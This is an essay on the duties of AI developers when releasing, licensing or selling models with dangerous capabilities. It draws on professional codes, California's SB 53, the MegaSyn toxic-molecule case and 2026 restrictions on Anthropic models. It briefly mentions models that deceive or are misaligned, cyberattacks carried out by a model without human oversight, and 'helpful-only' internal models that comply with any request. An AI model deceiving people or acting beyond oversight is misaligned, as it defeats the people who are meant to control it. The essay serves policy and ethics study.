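# What AI developers owe others when releasing or selling dangerous capabilities

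## Who owes what to whom when a dangerous AI system is released or sold

Companies and research groups that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes find that one of them could help someone do serious harm. They usually learn this before anyone outside does, and they then have to decide whether to publish the system, sell it, restrict it or keep it back. For example, a team might build a model that is very good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Some of the team might want to publish it so that the people who defend hospitals and banks could use it to repair their systems. A customer might want to pay for it, and a larger firm might want to buy the whole company. Any of these choices would affect people who have no say in the decision, and some would be irreversible.

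A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that would materially help cause severe harm. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) gives the examples of designing new biochemical weapons and persuading a person to commit a crime. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) adds deception and cyber offence, and warns that a general-purpose model can develop such capabilities without its developers intending it. It also distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do, and suggests a rule of thumb that a model is highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. That assumption suits release decisions because a developer cannot vouch for everyone who will later obtain the system.

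Many of these capabilities are dual-use, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains as usable for good or for evil. The flaw-finding model is an example. Withholding it denies it to defenders as well as attackers, so the team cannot decide what to do from the label "dangerous" alone.

Laws and companies set different thresholds for severe harm. SB 53, a September 2025 California law whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Companies set their own thresholds in safety frameworks, which are their published rules on the tests and safeguards a model needs before they continue training it or release it. One framework,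 quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), uses "High" for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for those that open a new kind of threat. An internal group approves the threat models behind those levels, so the company largely decides for itself what counts as dangerous.

### The forms of release and who keeps control

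*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed release a false dichotomy. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) distinguished six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open. A slightly different list suits a team that may also use the system itself or sell the firm. Its steps run roughly from easiest to hardest to reverse.

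| Form | What happens | Who controls the system afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | The developer keeps the system to itself and does not put it to work | The developer |
| Internal use | The developer's own staff work with the system | The developer, as long as its security holds |
| Restricted access | Chosen users reach the system through a service that the developer runs | The developer, which can watch use and cut it off |
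| Staged release | The developer publishes weaker versions first and stronger ones later, with time between to study effects | The developer, over the versions it still holds |
| Licence | A customer gets the right to use the system on contract terms, often with a copy | The customer, over any copy; the developer keeps a legal claim |
| Sale of the company | A buyer takes over the firm with its models, staff and contracts | The buyer |
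| Open weights | Anyone can download the model's trained parameters | Each person who holds a copy |

Withholding comes first because the developer can reverse that decision at any time. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, pointed out that AI research in general can always be released later but can't be reined in once it is out. She added that this reasoning, taken far enough, would stop useful work from spreading at all.

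Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is withholding a system entirely or using it internally. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) define internal use as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They describe staff often working with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Staff may also give a system powers that no customer would get, such as writing to the company's code or launching training runs. The company can still switch the system off, but the system's safeguards may be weaker than those on the company's public products. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used inside the companies that develop them first.

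Under restricted access, the weights stay on the developer's machines. Researchers also use the term structured access, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises as an interface through which the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. This gives the developer real but incomplete control. Solaiman notes that users share passwords and screens, and that attackers can sometimes compromise a system that only answers queries.

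In a staged release, a developer gives up control one version at a time. Whether a stage can be reversed depends on how the developer publishes it. Once a small model's weights are open, the developer cannot recall them, even if it still withholds the larger model. The Partnership on AI, an organisation that convenes companies and other groups on AI policy, lists some related methods. A developer can delay publication until safeguards exist, announce a date in advance, or wait for an outside event, such as another group coming close to the same result. Announcing a date gives others time to prepare and, unlike a promise to reconsider, commits the developer to publishing.

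A developer's control over a licensed system depends largely on whether the customer receives a copy. If the system stays on the developer's servers, the licence is a form of paid restricted access. If the customer receives the weights, the developer has to rely on contract terms that forbid certain uses, and on going to court when someone breaks them. Solaiman calls gating an unreliable technical mechanism for downloadable systems, because researchers share files within their circles and the developer cannot fully monitor them. Anyone who holds the weights can also weaken or remove safety controls such as content filters.

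Selling a company need not spread copies of its AI system, since one owner still holds the system and could shut it down. But the sellers give up control over every later release, including releases of systems not yet built, except for any say the sale contract gives them. A sale therefore ranks below a licence, which covers a particular system for a particular customer.

Once a model's weights are openly released, nobody controls how it is used. "Open source" in AI often means only that the weights are public, though a fully open release also includes the source code, training data and documentation. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes making a component available from making it accessible. A very large model, for example, can be available to download but inaccessible to people whose computers can't run it. Developers should not rely too much on this barrier, because it falls as computing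 gets cheaper, and by then copies of the files will have spread widely.

### The parties

The people who could be harmed form the largest group and have the least say. Most of them will never deal with the developer. Crootof's list of factors to weigh before publication includes whether they would learn of the injury, be able to trace it to its source, and have any means of redress. People disagree about how much a developer owes them when a third party causes the harm. Solaiman cites a survey of researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced language models, in which about half thought professionals should bear responsibility for downstream misuse of a system they had released. At the least, a developer owes these people a serious attempt to find out how the system could harm them.

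Customers have a contract, which gives them a more definite claim to a system that does what the seller said and to honesty about its dangers and limits. The system may also put them at risk. The employer can expect competent work, loyalty and discretion from its staff. A decision to withhold work also affects colleagues. The Partnership on AI describes a researcher who withholds a discovery for fear of misuse and loses the professional credit for it.

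These groups are close to the ones in the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, which covers duties to the public, clients, employers, colleagues and the profession. A release decision involves two more groups. One is other developers, because a competitor can take advantage of a company's caution. In a second example from the Partnership on AI, an organisation holds back its system to work on safeguards, and a competitor uses the delay to launch something similar without them. Developers don't owe rivals commercial favours, but they may owe it to each other to warn of shared dangers and keep any commitments they have made together.

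Finally, developers owe the state compliance with the law and truthful information. SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A government may also want to buy the system, but its wishes as a customer do not have the force of law.

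### Role, promise and law

Some duties come with a professional role. Engineers have these duties whoever employs them, and professional bodies set them out in codes of conduct for their members. An employer cannot excuse an engineer from a duty to the public, because the engineer does not owe that duty to the employer.

Some duties exist because someone made a promise, and the person who received the promise can usually waive it. Employment agreements and customer contracts work this way, and the parties can sue to enforce them. A voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law required the company to make, is harder to classify. The company made it to the public, so it is unclear who could waive it and often unclear who could enforce it.

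A law applies to developers whether or not they consent, but only in the cases its wording covers. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight". If a criminal directed the flaw-finding model step by step in an attack on a hospital, the attack might therefore fall outside that part of the definition, however much damage it did, but the team would still have every moral reason to consider the risk of such an attack.

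Legal duties also depend on the form of release. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report on a model when it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party. Providing a model mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count, so a prospective buyer who only tests it would seem not to trigger the report. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. They must review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper point out that the law never defines the word. Federal law could still displace these rules. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most capable models, was still waiting for a committee hearing.

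A promise can also become a legal duty. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

The duties that come from a person's role, promises and the law can conflict. Suppose that an engineer who assesses catastrophic risks finds that a model gives expert-level help in making a nerve agent. Her managers have heard her concerns but still intend to sell access, and her contract forbids her to discuss test results with outsiders. Her role gives her a duty to warn someone, but she has promised to keep quiet. California law resolves part of this conflict. The company cannot enforce a contract that stops her from telling the Attorney General or a federal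 authority if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The provision does not mention newspapers. It also does not cover a colleague in sales who saw the same results, because it protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address such risks. He would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, if it covered his case.

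### The employee, the company and the missing licence

An engineer and her employer have different duties regarding the same model. The company decides on the release, signs the contract and answers to the regulator. SB 53 places its publishing and reporting duties on the developer. It protects an engineer who speaks up but does not require her to. Professional codes apply to individuals rather than companies. A company's obligations therefore come mostly from law and its own promises, while an employee's come mostly from her role and employment contract.

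The person with a professional duty to the public seldom controls the release of a dangerous AI system, which is usually up to a company that has no professional role. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that private AI companies and their employees owe fiduciary duties (duties to put another's interests first) mainly to shareholders, and that nothing gives the public's interests priority over commercial ones. He also observed that no single person fully understands a large system, and that a fault can rarely be traced to one member of the team.

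Employees have obligations too. An engineer is responsible for what she approves, what she says about the tests and what she hides, even if she is not responsible for the sale. Founders and senior managers are responsible for more, because they often have both the professional role and the power to decide. It remains unsettled who should weigh the risks before a release or sale. The Partnership on AI notes that researchers rarely have training in risk assessment, and Crootof lists possible assessors ranging from the research team to an independent board or an international organisation.

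A doctor in the engineer's place would also risk losing a licence. Medicine can exclude people who practise it badly, and Mittelstadt attributed that power to three things AI development lacks: a patient whose interests come first, a long history of agreed norms, and institutions that judge hard cases and punish misconduct. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never see the people their work affects. He conceded that hospitals also face commercial pressure, but said that strict rules protect their patients. Without an agreed standard of care, it is hard to say what a licensing exam for AI developers would test.

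NCEES, the body that runs licensing exams for American engineers, first offered one in software engineering in 2013. The exam drew 81 candidates over five sittings, with only 19 people registering in April 2018, and NCEES dropped it after April 2019. The low turnout suggests that few engineers needed the qualification to find work, but it is little evidence of whether a compulsory one would have changed anyone's conduct. Proposals to license AI developers as medicine licenses doctors go back at least to *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021). A framework described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) would license the companies, but it was not yet a bill in late November 2026. For now, no professional body can stop anyone an AI company hires from working on its systems.

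## What professional codes say about releasing a dangerous system

Several professional bodies have written codes of conduct for people who do this work. The fullest comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals. ACM (2018) addresses its code to everyone who works in computing, including students, but only ACM members commit themselves to it. In January 2019, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society for AI researchers, adopted its own version. AAAI kept ACM's principles and their numbers, replaced "computing professional" with "AI professional", and added nothing about publishing or selling models, so members of the two societies have almost identical duties.

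The Software Engineering Code, which ACM and the IEEE Computer Society wrote together, is older. The copy on the IEEE Computer Society's website in November 2026 still carried the 1999 text. The code sets out obligations for anyone who claims to be a software engineer, whether or not they belong to either society. IEEE, the Computer Society's parent body, has a separate code for engineers of every kind and has strengthened it. In an older version, IEEE members accepted responsibility for making decisions "consistent with" public safety. In later wording, members agree to hold the safety, health and welfare of the public "paramount" and to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public or the environment.

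ACM may revise its code again. *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* (Wolf, 2024) mentions a presidential task force on the code and lists projects on applying it to non-members and on its role in AI ethics. All four codes are rules for people, unlike Microsoft's 37-page draft code of conduct, which sets rules for the company's models (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

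### Duties before a release

None of the codes has a clause on releasing a system, so a developer has to piece the duties together from clauses on harm, testing and security.

ACM's principle 1.2, "Avoid harm", requires people to consider the effects of a decision on everyone it touches. If the decision causes unintended harm, those responsible must undo or reduce it as far as they can. A developer can undo little of the harm after openly releasing a model's weights, so it must meet nearly all of this duty before release.

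Principle 2.5 is more specific, calling for "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers must reassess them often while the system is in use, or not deploy it. In *ACM Code of Ethics*, an article in Communications of the ACM explaining changes to the code, the task force that drafted it described an earlier version of this passage as offering suggestions for managing the release of self-modifying systems.

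Reassessment is only useful if the developer can act on the result. Once a customer has a copy, the developer can't require the customer to act on new findings unless the contract gives the developer that power. Principle 2.5 therefore seems to weigh against open weights, and against licences with no right of recall, when the risks are hard to predict. ACM did not state this explicitly or define "deployed".

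Principle 2.9, on security, comes closest to recommending that a developer withhold a system. Where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, "the best option may be to not implement the system". ACM added this sentence late, after the third draft. Donald Gotterbarn, who chaired the task force, was blunter when the code came out. In Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), he said that professionals should ask themselves whether to facilitate things that are bad for society, and that under the code they should not. The article took the code to mean that companies should not market some products.

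The ACM code says only that not implementing a system "may" be the best option, and it is about building a system rather than what to do with one that already exists. Applied strictly, this guidance would rule out almost every dual-use tool, because someone will predictably misuse it. ACM's booklet on the code notes that public repositories host penetration-testing tools (programs for breaking into systems, often used to test them), and it treats the role of professionals in disrupting services that host potentially malicious material as unsettled.

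Principle 3.1 also requires founders and managers to make the public good the central concern of all computing work. Its list of the stages of that work runs from research to disposal but omits sale. Under principle 3.7, leaders whose system becomes part of society's infrastructure must set fair policies on access to it, including for people who may have been excluded. This can favour wider release. If hospitals came to depend on the flaw-finding model to protect their equipment, its developer would owe them more than it did when the model was an experiment. Where no suitable standard of care exists for such systems, professionals also have a duty to ensure that someone develops one. ACM's second draft had said only that there "may be" such a duty.

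Under clause 1.03 of the Software Engineering Code, an individual engineer should approve software only if she has a well-founded belief that it is safe and passes appropriate tests, among other conditions. The clause is awkward to apply to a flaw-finding model, because the model might be safe for the person running it and dangerous to everyone else. But under the same clause, the ultimate effect of the work should also be to the public good, so she can't approve the model merely because it works as designed.

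ACM's most practical guidance on release comes from a fictional case in its booklet about a much less dangerous system. A medical researcher named Quinn builds a tool that links anonymous genetic records, clinical diagnoses and social media posts. Quinn finds a bug and suggests publishing the source code so that others can check the work. ACM warns that publishing the tool would create unpredictable risks of identifying patients, even if the team kept its own data private. It advises the team to consult the ethics review board that approved the study, though it concedes that the board may lack the expertise to see the danger. It also suggests giving the code only to people who request it, on restricted terms.

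Like Quinn's team, an AI company with a dangerous model could ask for outside review and offer restricted access to the people who need to check its work. But Quinn's team already had a board to go to, and the code doesn't require a private company to set one up. Under Principle 2.4, professionals should seek review from peers and stakeholders only "whenever appropriate".

### Intended harm and the weapons case

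Some customers want a system because it can do damage. ACM's earlier code (ACM, 1992) prohibited using computing technology in ways that harm users, the public, employees or employers. The 2018 code allows harm to be an intentional part of a system if those responsible ensure that it is "ethically justified" and keep it to a minimum. ACM added this exception in the third draft to make clear that the code does not prohibit working in the defence industry, as it explained in a footnote.

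A critique published in 2018 argued that principle 1.2 now condones intended harm too broadly and does not require the people responsible to seek any outside justification. It also argued that the principle fails the test in principle 2.3 of the same code, under which a rule may be unethical if it causes recognisable harm, and that the change to principle 1.2 undermines the good that the rest of the revision did.

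The task force's account in Communications of the ACM comes closest to a reply, though it appeared before the critique. Some people who commented on the second draft thought principle 1.2 was inconsistent with military and police work, where some systems are partly designed to cause harm. The task force changed the guidance to address this concern and distinguished more sharply between intended and unintended harm. This explains why ACM wanted an exception, but not why the people who intend the harm should decide whether it is justified.

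ACM's case studies suggest that it reads the exception fairly narrowly. In one, a fictional web host protects criminals' servers and refuses every request to remove them. Security companies and government organisations build a worm, a self-spreading program, to destroy the malicious services. ACM judged the worm consistent with the code, but its creators had to limit the damage to the host's systems and take precautions to protect the host's innocent customers. It concluded that professionals should resort to malicious actions only after other approaches have failed. In a similar real incident in 2008, an internet provider simply disconnected the web host McColo.

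ACM's *Case Study* on automated weapons reaches the opposite verdict. Q Industries, an invented defence contractor, makes bomb-disposal robots and drones that monitor crowds. After protesters attack its machines, it adds facial recognition and then automated tear gas, pepper spray and acoustic weapons. Several governments then ask it in secret meetings for lethal versions, with capabilities ranging from targeted shootings to small explosives, and Q's leaders agree. Several of its original engineers resign. Some of them had already warned that someone could tamper with the non-lethal weapons and replace the tear gas with poison. When Q learns that the former engineers plan to speak publicly, it sues them for breaching their confidentiality agreements.

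ACM found that the harm was not ethically justified and that Q's leaders had broken the code. It faulted them for neglecting the risks of machine learning and for building products that governments could use to suppress protest. It concluded that the engineers were right to speak out and that breaking their agreements would be ethically justified. But it said that Q's lawsuit was also justified and that, under principle 2.3, the engineers must accept the consequences.

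The weapons case weakens the claim that ACM condones intended harm too freely, since a government's wish to buy the weapons did not make the harm acceptable. It does not answer the complaint about procedure, because Q's leaders could have read principle 1.2, decided that their weapons were justified and gone ahead without asking anyone. A developer selling a model that can attack computer systems could do the same, and it may have to rely on a justification from the buyer, such as national defence, that it cannot check.

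### The duty to keep agreements

In imperative 2.6 of its 1992 code, ACM told members to "honor contracts, agreements, and assigned responsibilities", and called keeping commitments a matter of integrity and honesty. Its explanation was mostly about work for a client or an employer. It said members should make sure that the parts of a system perform as intended, keep the other party informed of progress, and ask for a change to any assignment they can't complete as defined. ACM acknowledged that other ethical principles might sometimes take priority, and warned that someone who carried out an assignment against her own judgement would remain responsible for the results.

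This imperative gradually turned into a rule about competence. In principle 2.6 of the second draft of its new code, ACM told professionals to accept only responsibilities for which they had or could obtain the expertise, "and honor those commitments". The third draft kept a similar phrase. The final version of the principle is headed "Perform work only in areas of competence" and does not mention honouring commitments. The duty remains in one sentence of principle 1.3, on honesty, where ACM states that "commitments should be honored".

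The duty became less prominent but possibly broader. The drafts had tied it to work that a professional agreed to do, while the final sentence covers any commitment, including a promise to a competitor. The word "should" does not make the duty optional. The task force explained in Communications of the ACM that it preferred "should" to "must" because principles can conflict, and a person who "must" follow two incompatible principles will violate the code whatever she does. A developer may therefore have a good reason to break a promise, but under the code, she should be able to explain it.

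### A ten-day offer

Suppose a firm of nine people has built a flaw-finding model. Its two founders have promised another laboratory in writing that they will consult it before any sale. A buyer now offers to purchase an exclusive licence and wants a copy of the weights. The offer expires in ten days and includes a secrecy clause that would forbid the firm from telling anyone about the deal or what the model can do. The founders belong to ACM and AAAI, and the engineer who tests the model belongs to IEEE.

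The founders need to know what they are selling. Principle 2.5 requires a thorough evaluation of the system and its possible risks, and the Software Engineering Code requires adequate testing. Neither makes an exception for a buyer's deadline. If the engineer has not finished her tests by the tenth day, she can't have the well-founded belief that clause 1.03 requires, and she should not approve the model. Clause 5.11 forbids the founders, as her managers, to ask her to act against the Software Engineering Code, and clause 5.12 forbids them to punish her for raising ethical concerns. They could still sign without her approval, but under principle 1.2 they would then be responsible for harm they had not tried to foresee.

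The founders also have to be honest with the buyer. Principle 1.3 requires them to disclose the system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems to "the appropriate parties", which clearly include someone about to license the model. They should also mention their promise to the other laboratory. Otherwise the buyer may wrongly believe that they are free to sign within ten days, and clause 1.06 of the Software Engineering Code requires engineers to avoid deception.

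The promise is a commitment under principle 1.3, so the founders should consult the laboratory. The laboratory presumably wanted to be heard before someone else gained control of the model, and an exclusive licence with a copy of the weights would give the buyer much of that control. No code defines "licence" or "sale", but skipping the consultation because the deal is a licence would be hard to reconcile with a principle that forbids misleading claims.

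The founders have not signed the secrecy clause, so it does not yet prevent them from keeping their promise. But Principle 1.7 asks them to protect confidential information that others have entrusted to them, which may include the buyer's name and price. They can still tell the laboratory that they are considering a sale, describe the kind of buyer and the rights it would get, and ask for comments within a few days. They can also ask the buyer to allow a confidential conversation with the laboratory. If the buyer refuses, and the laboratory can't give useful advice without knowing who the buyer is, they can ask the laboratory to release them from the promise. Unless it does, they should let the offer lapse. If they signed first, they would be making a second promise knowing that they could not keep both.

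No code ranks an earlier promise above a later one. The codes all put the public good first, so an emergency might justify breaking the earlier promise, for instance if attackers were already using a flaw that only the buyer could repair. A deadline the buyer chose for its own convenience would not count as an emergency.

The codes give less guidance on exclusivity, so the founders have to weigh the considerations themselves. Under principle 1.1, professionals should consider whether the results of their work will be broadly accessible, and an exclusive licence would keep the model from most people who could use it for defence. It would also keep the model from most attackers, which counts in the licence's favour under principle 1.2. Principle 3.7 would require fair access if the model were already part of society's infrastructure, but it is new and has no users.

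The codes also don't settle several questions that will matter within the ten days. They don't specify how long a consultation should last or how much the founders must reveal. The founders have promised only to consult the laboratory, and the codes don't specify how much weight its objection should carry. They also don't specify which uses a licence should forbid, or whether the firm should be able to take the model back. Principle 2.5 gives the founders a reason to ask for continued monitoring, but they would have to write that into the contract and persuade the buyer to accept it.

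### When secrecy conflicts with reporting danger

Suppose the founders sign anyway. Three weeks later, the engineer finds that the model can take over a common type of hospital infusion pump, which delivers drugs to patients. She tells the founders. They reply that the licence forbids them to discuss the model's abilities, and they do nothing. All the codes require her to report the danger, but they differ on whom she may tell.

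| Code | What she must report | Whom she may tell | Effect of confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM and AAAI, principles 1.2 and 1.7 | Signs of system risks that might result in harm | Leaders, then others if leaders do not act | She may reveal evidence of a violation of the law, the organisation's rules or the code, but only to "appropriate authorities" |
| IEEE, clause on public safety | Factors that might endanger the public or the environment | Not specified | The clause makes no exception for it |
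| IEEE Computer Society and ACM, clauses 1.04 and 2.05 | Actual or potential danger that she reasonably believes to be associated with the software | "Appropriate persons or authorities" | She keeps information secret only where that is consistent with the public interest and the law |

The Software Engineering Code gives her the clearest permission. Its duty of confidentiality ends where secrecy would be against the public interest, and the pump's manufacturer is surely an appropriate person to tell because it can repair the flaw. The order of steps is also fairly clear. She should first raise a significant violation with the people involved, unless that would be impossible, counterproductive or dangerous (clause 6.12). When it is clear that consulting them would be no use, she should report it to the appropriate authorities (clause 6.13).

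*The Public Is the Priority* (2009), by Gotterbarn and Miller, who both helped write that code, considers a similar conflict in a hypothetical case. A company that sells radar for seeing through walls asks the radar's lead programmer to build a second product that secretly shifts a target's apparent position by several metres. The company could then sell the radar to one side and the countermeasure to its adversaries, and it orders her to keep quiet for reasons of national security. The paper concludes that the duty to the public outranks loyalty to the employer. The programmer should first consult managers and executives, and perhaps an ethics adviser or a lawyer. If the company still insists on endangering the public, she should take her concerns outside the company, though the paper acknowledges that the personal consequences might be catastrophic for her.

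The engineer's position is weaker under the ACM code, partly because its wording changed. Under the 1992 code, other principles could release a member from a duty of confidentiality, so the duty to report danger might have been enough. The 2018 code lets her disclose confidential information only if it is evidence of a violation, and a dangerous model is not by itself a violation. She would have to argue that the founders broke the code by ignoring her warning. That argument is reasonable, since principle 1.2 requires them to reduce unintended harm, but she would have to show more than that the pumps are unsafe. Even then, principle 1.7 allows disclosure only to appropriate authorities, which would include a health regulator but probably not the manufacturer.

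The weapons case suggests that ACM would be more lenient in practice. Q's engineers planned to speak to the public, which is hardly an appropriate authority, yet ACM cited principle 1.7 among its reasons for supporting them. It did not explain how the principle covers public disclosure. The case also suggests that, even if ACM thought the engineer had done the right thing, it would accept the firm's right to sue her. ACM's approval would therefore not protect her in court, and she would need whistleblower law for that.

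### What the bodies can do to members

If the founders broke their promise, someone at the other laboratory could complain to ACM. The 1992 code mentioned only one penalty, loss of membership for gross misconduct. The task force wanted a wider range, and the August 2022 version of ACM's enforcement procedure lists many milder penalties, including a letter of admonishment, counselling, community service, and temporary bans from conferences or volunteer work. ACM can also stop a member from publishing in its journals, suspend her or expel her. None of these penalties would undo a licence or compensate the laboratory.

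A contested complaint could take a long time. Under the 2022 procedure, ACM's ethics committee aimed to finish a preliminary inquiry within six months. If the committee's chair recommended a penalty and the member disputed it, the case went to ACM's governing Council, where three-quarters of all members had to agree that a violation had probably occurred and approve the penalty. The chair could instead offer a hearing before three Council members, two of whom had to agree. ACM finished updating its enforcement policy in March 2024, according to Wolf, so some of these details may have changed. A member who loses now has 30 days to appeal to an ACM appeals committee and must present new material or other substantive information.

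AAAI can discipline members who break its code, including by suspending or expelling them. The IEEE code is a pledge by IEEE members, so it does not bind engineers who never joined. The Software Engineering Code applies more widely but sets no penalties. It states that violations are inconsistent with being a professional software engineer, and depends on colleagues and employers to take violations seriously. If the founders belonged to none of these societies, the laboratory could only complain to the founders themselves or go to court.

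The secrecy clause could also protect the founders from a complaint to ACM. Under the 2022 procedure, a complaint normally had to arrive within 180 days of the alleged violation, though the chair could decide to hear a later one. A laboratory that learned of the licence a year after the founders signed it might be too late. If the laboratory sued the founders, ACM could decline the complaint or wait until the case was over.

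## Choosing between open release, restricted access and withholding

No professional code has a clause on release, so developers have to judge each case themselves. They need to ask how severe the harm could be, how much the release would add to what people can already get, whether they could undo the release, who would gain, and who would bear the risk. The nine-person firm with the flaw-finding model could discuss these questions in an afternoon, but answering some of them might take weeks of testing.

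### The questions for a release decision

How dangerous a model is depends on what it could affect as well as how well it works. A model that finds flaws in photo-sharing apps is less dangerous than an equally skilled one that finds them in infusion pumps. Developers should consider the worst result a competent attacker could plausibly achieve, and how likely it is, because an open release would reach attackers of every kind.

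They should then compare the model with what attackers already have. If free tools find the same flaws, releasing the model adds little danger. The added danger may depend on the attacker. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* separates laypeople, knowledgeable small groups with some resources, and state-level organisations. Its example of the middle group is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. A state may be able to rebuild a withheld model or dataset, and a layperson may be unable to use one. Withholding therefore probably matters most for people in between, who have a motive and some skill but lack what the system would give them. The founders should make the same comparison for defenders. A hospital with no security team might gain far more from the model than a bank with a large one.

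Being able to reverse a release matters most when the evidence about its risks is poor. If severe harm is possible and the tests are incomplete, the developer should start with a form of release that it can reverse.

This protection also leaves customers at risk of losing access. On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and a related model, Mythos 5. The Next Web reported that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign-born staff and that the company had to disable both models for every customer worldwide. A hospital that relied on either model for its security would have lost access overnight.

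The founders should count their own gain separately from everyone else's, since they are making the decision. They should also ask whether a narrower release would deliver most of the benefit. If the main beneficiaries are a few dozen makers of medical equipment, restricted access could reach nearly all of them. Restricted access would work less well if the benefit came from thousands of researchers adapting the model in ways the firm could not foresee.

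The people a release puts at risk may gain nothing from it. A patient attached to an infusion pump with a security flaw did not choose the release and can't fix the pump. The manufacturer can, but hospitals may take months to install the fix. Even if a release would do more good than harm overall, the developer owes the people it endangers a reasonable chance beforehand to protect themselves or be protected by others.

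If the possible harm is minor, or the release adds nothing to what attackers already have, either is enough for the founders to publish without much further thought. The hard cases combine severe possible harm with real uncertainty about how much the release would add. A mistaken restriction delays defenders somewhat and loses the firm some revenue, while a mistaken open release could cause harm for years. Because an open release can't be undone, whoever wants one should have to show that it is justified.

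### The drug-discovery firm that found toxic agents

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company that develops software for drug discovery, makes a program called MegaSyn that proposes new molecules that might work as medicines. In 2021 someone from the company spoke at a conference on how new technologies affect arms control. According to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, an invitation to that conference often prompts speakers to think about how others could misuse their work. The company's researchers did so, and found that MegaSyn could also propose poisons.

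In under six hours, the software generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, points out that nobody made or tested any of them. The experiment showed how easily someone could misuse drug-discovery software, but not that the new molecules were as toxic as predicted.

Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) published the result as a warning in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* and withheld the operational detail. Two of the four authors worked for the company. One of the two who did not, Filippa Lentzos, co-directed a centre for science and security at King's College London. The authors also briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, as Scientific American reported in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make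 Chemical Weapons*. In July 2024 the company's chief executive was still giving the warning, at a US government seminar on chemical security (Ekins 2024, *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security*).

Urbina and colleagues also suggested that developers could offer such models through an online interface they control, and supply code and data on request. Their own company would restrict any models it made available to the public. They also suggested a hotline for telling the authorities about people trying to develop toxic molecules. With these measures, legitimate researchers could still use the models, but the developer would know who they were.

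Some readers thought the warning was overblown. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) objected that the world already had enough chemical warfare agents without AI inventing more. If a would-be poisoner's main obstacle is making and delivering an agent, a longer list of candidates doesn't help much. The objection is a good reason not to treat every drug-discovery program as a weapon, but a weaker reason to publish the details, because the warning worked without them.

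The authors had published their finding without the means of repeating it. The founders with the flaw-finding model could similarly announce what kinds of equipment are vulnerable and tell only the manufacturers where the flaws are. Announcing that something is possible may still encourage others to try it. But drug-discovery companies could hardly guard against a danger they had never heard of, and King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the paper as a wake-up call to them.

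### The restrictions of 2026

Four years later, the largest AI companies were making similar decisions about much more capable systems. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not broadly release Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Under the name Project Glasswing, it gave access to organisations that build or maintain critical software. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* listed Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them.

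Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said that the company had had models of this class since February. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported his account that only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them until June, when stronger safeguards were ready. Anthropic then released Fable 5, which blocked high-risk requests, to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organisations. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* described Mythos 5 as a version of Fable without the strict safeguards on biology and cyber attacks.

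Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Anthropic, claimed that a group on the chat service Discord got into Mythos Preview on its first day, despite the restrictions on access. If that is right, a developer should plan for some unauthorized access even when the weights never leave its machines.

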